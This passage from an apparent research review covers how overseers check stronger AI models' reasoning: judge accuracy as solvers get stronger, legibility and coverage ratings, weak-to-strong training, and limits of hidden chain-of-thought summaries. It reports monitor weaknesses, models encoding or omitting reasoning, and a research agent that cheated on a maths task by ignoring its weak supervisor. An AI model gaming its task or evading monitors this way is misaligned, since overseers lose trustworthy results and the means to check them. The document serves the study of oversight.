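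### Errors by stronger agents

An overseer can estimate the success rate with flawed plans by planting errors in plans or by using problems with known answers that the strong agent got wrong. The estimate may be too low for a more capable strong agent, whose mistakes may be harder to detect.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found this pattern with 15 models that each solved problems and judged solutions. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. The judges saw no answer key and, where possible, received equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. As the models writing the solutions became stronger, the judges rejected a much smaller share of the incorrect ones. They also accepted slightly more of the correct ones, but not enough to make up for the additional incorrect ones they missed.

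A stronger judge does not always help much. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability, but this did not hold on very easy or very hard problems. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was little better at filtering out mistakes than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful result on difficult, open-ended mathematics. Three models judged each step of their own solutions, and human annotators judged the same steps. The models consistently agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right when writing the solutions. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have caught some of their errors. But each solution was judged by the same model that wrote it, so the result is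 only indirect evidence about weaker judges.

A monitor can also approve text that had little to do with the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) warns that monitors scoring individual steps may reward fluent writing produced after the model has settled on its answer. Cutting a trace off at such steps preserved or improved the final answer more often than cutting it off at comparison steps.

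### Rating the reasoning directly

An overseer can ask a capable model how easily a person could follow the reasoning, instead of having a weak model use it. Emmons and colleagues have a model rate the reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, which is how much of the necessary reasoning the trace contains.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A trace containing only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from. A complete explanation in German scores 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility if the question was in English. A weak model that reads German could use that explanation, so a transfer test would miss the problem for an English-speaking overseer.

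To check the ratings, Emmons and colleagues damaged good traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language sharply lowered the legibility score. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility high. The method can therefore serve its main purpose, which is to detect when a model starts to encode or omit its reasoning.

Rating also takes much less compute than measuring transfer utility, for which Roytburg and colleagues needed about 6.4 million runs of weak models. But the ratings did little to distinguish current models. All five that Emmons and colleagues tested scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. On MATH, by contrast, transfer utility ranged from 0.34 to 0.60.

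The ratings also depend on the rater. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's ability implicitly determines which steps a trace can skip. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater, the legibility score of Qwen3 235B fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, although the other scores changed less. Coverage is essentially a prediction that a person could reach the answer from the trace. A transfer test can check that kind of prediction, at least for model readers.

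Neither method shows whether a readable argument is correct. Emmons and colleagues rate only traces that end in correct answers, and do not penalize mistakes in the reasoning. They also measure how a model normally behaves, not how it behaves when trying to deceive a monitor. They advise against using the scores as a training target, because a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.

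The automated graders that developers use in training do not fill this gap. Roytburg and colleagues compared transfer utility with the scores of three open reward models, which rate responses or individual steps. Among traces with correct answers, the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility.

### Learning from a weak supervisor

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on a weak model's labels, so the weak model helps the strong one, the reverse of plan transfer. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that the strong model could outperform its supervisor. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes this to the strong model's better internal representations.

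Success would mean that an overseer could sometimes train a model well without being able to tell whether a particular solution was sound. It would not be evidence that the strong model's reasoning is legible, because the weak supervisor does not have to follow that reasoning.

Later work has explained when this can happen and improved the methods. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Medvedev and colleagues that it can happen even in random feature networks, a very simple kind of neural network. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict which of the weak model's labels are correct, using the weak model's internal activity. Strong models trained only on the trusted labels did almost as well as those trained on correct labels, on general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles. *DC-W2S* also selects the more reliable weak labels, but uses them to train a model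 that judges reasoning steps in biology. This is closer to oversight because it could produce a better monitor.

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents searched for better methods. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap on a test of which chat responses people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, but produced no significant improvement when researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

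The agents could improve their methods because a server scored each attempt against correct labels, which an overseer of a more capable model might not have. They also found ways to cheat. On the mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. The researchers were able to detect this and disqualify the result only because they understood the agent's method. Anthropic warns that future models' ideas may become much harder for people to verify.

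### When only a summary is available

All of these checks on reasoning require something to read, but several leading developers withhold the raw traces. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 omit it by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says users can request summaries but not the reasoning itself, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts.

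An outside evaluator does not control how the developer produces such a summary. If a weak agent succeeds with the summary, the summarizing model may have supplied a missing step or removed a confused one. If the weak agent fails, the summary may have left out something that was clear in the original. The evaluator can't compare the summary with the original, or have the same summarizer write a plan from the problem alone to see what it adds.

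Monitoring has the same limitation. A monitor that approves a summary cannot detect an error the summarizer omitted or corrected. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer does not reliably solve this, because the model may write a new explanation instead. Anthropic also says some Claude models may refuse such requests.

Outsiders can still learn a little about what a summary leaves out. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each response, so an evaluator can compare the summary's length with the original's. A detailed summary may also be enough for some checks. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that finds errors in reasoning and can work on summaries with dozens of steps, although it provides less detail than with raw traces.

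Raw traces are available for some other models. *When the Chain Breaks* lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providing them in March 2026. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to access the traces of its open models. It advises against showing them to end users but notes that they may be useful for research. Outside researchers can therefore run the full test on these models. For models with hidden traces, only the developer, or an evaluator it gives access to, can test whether a weaker reader can follow the original reasoning.
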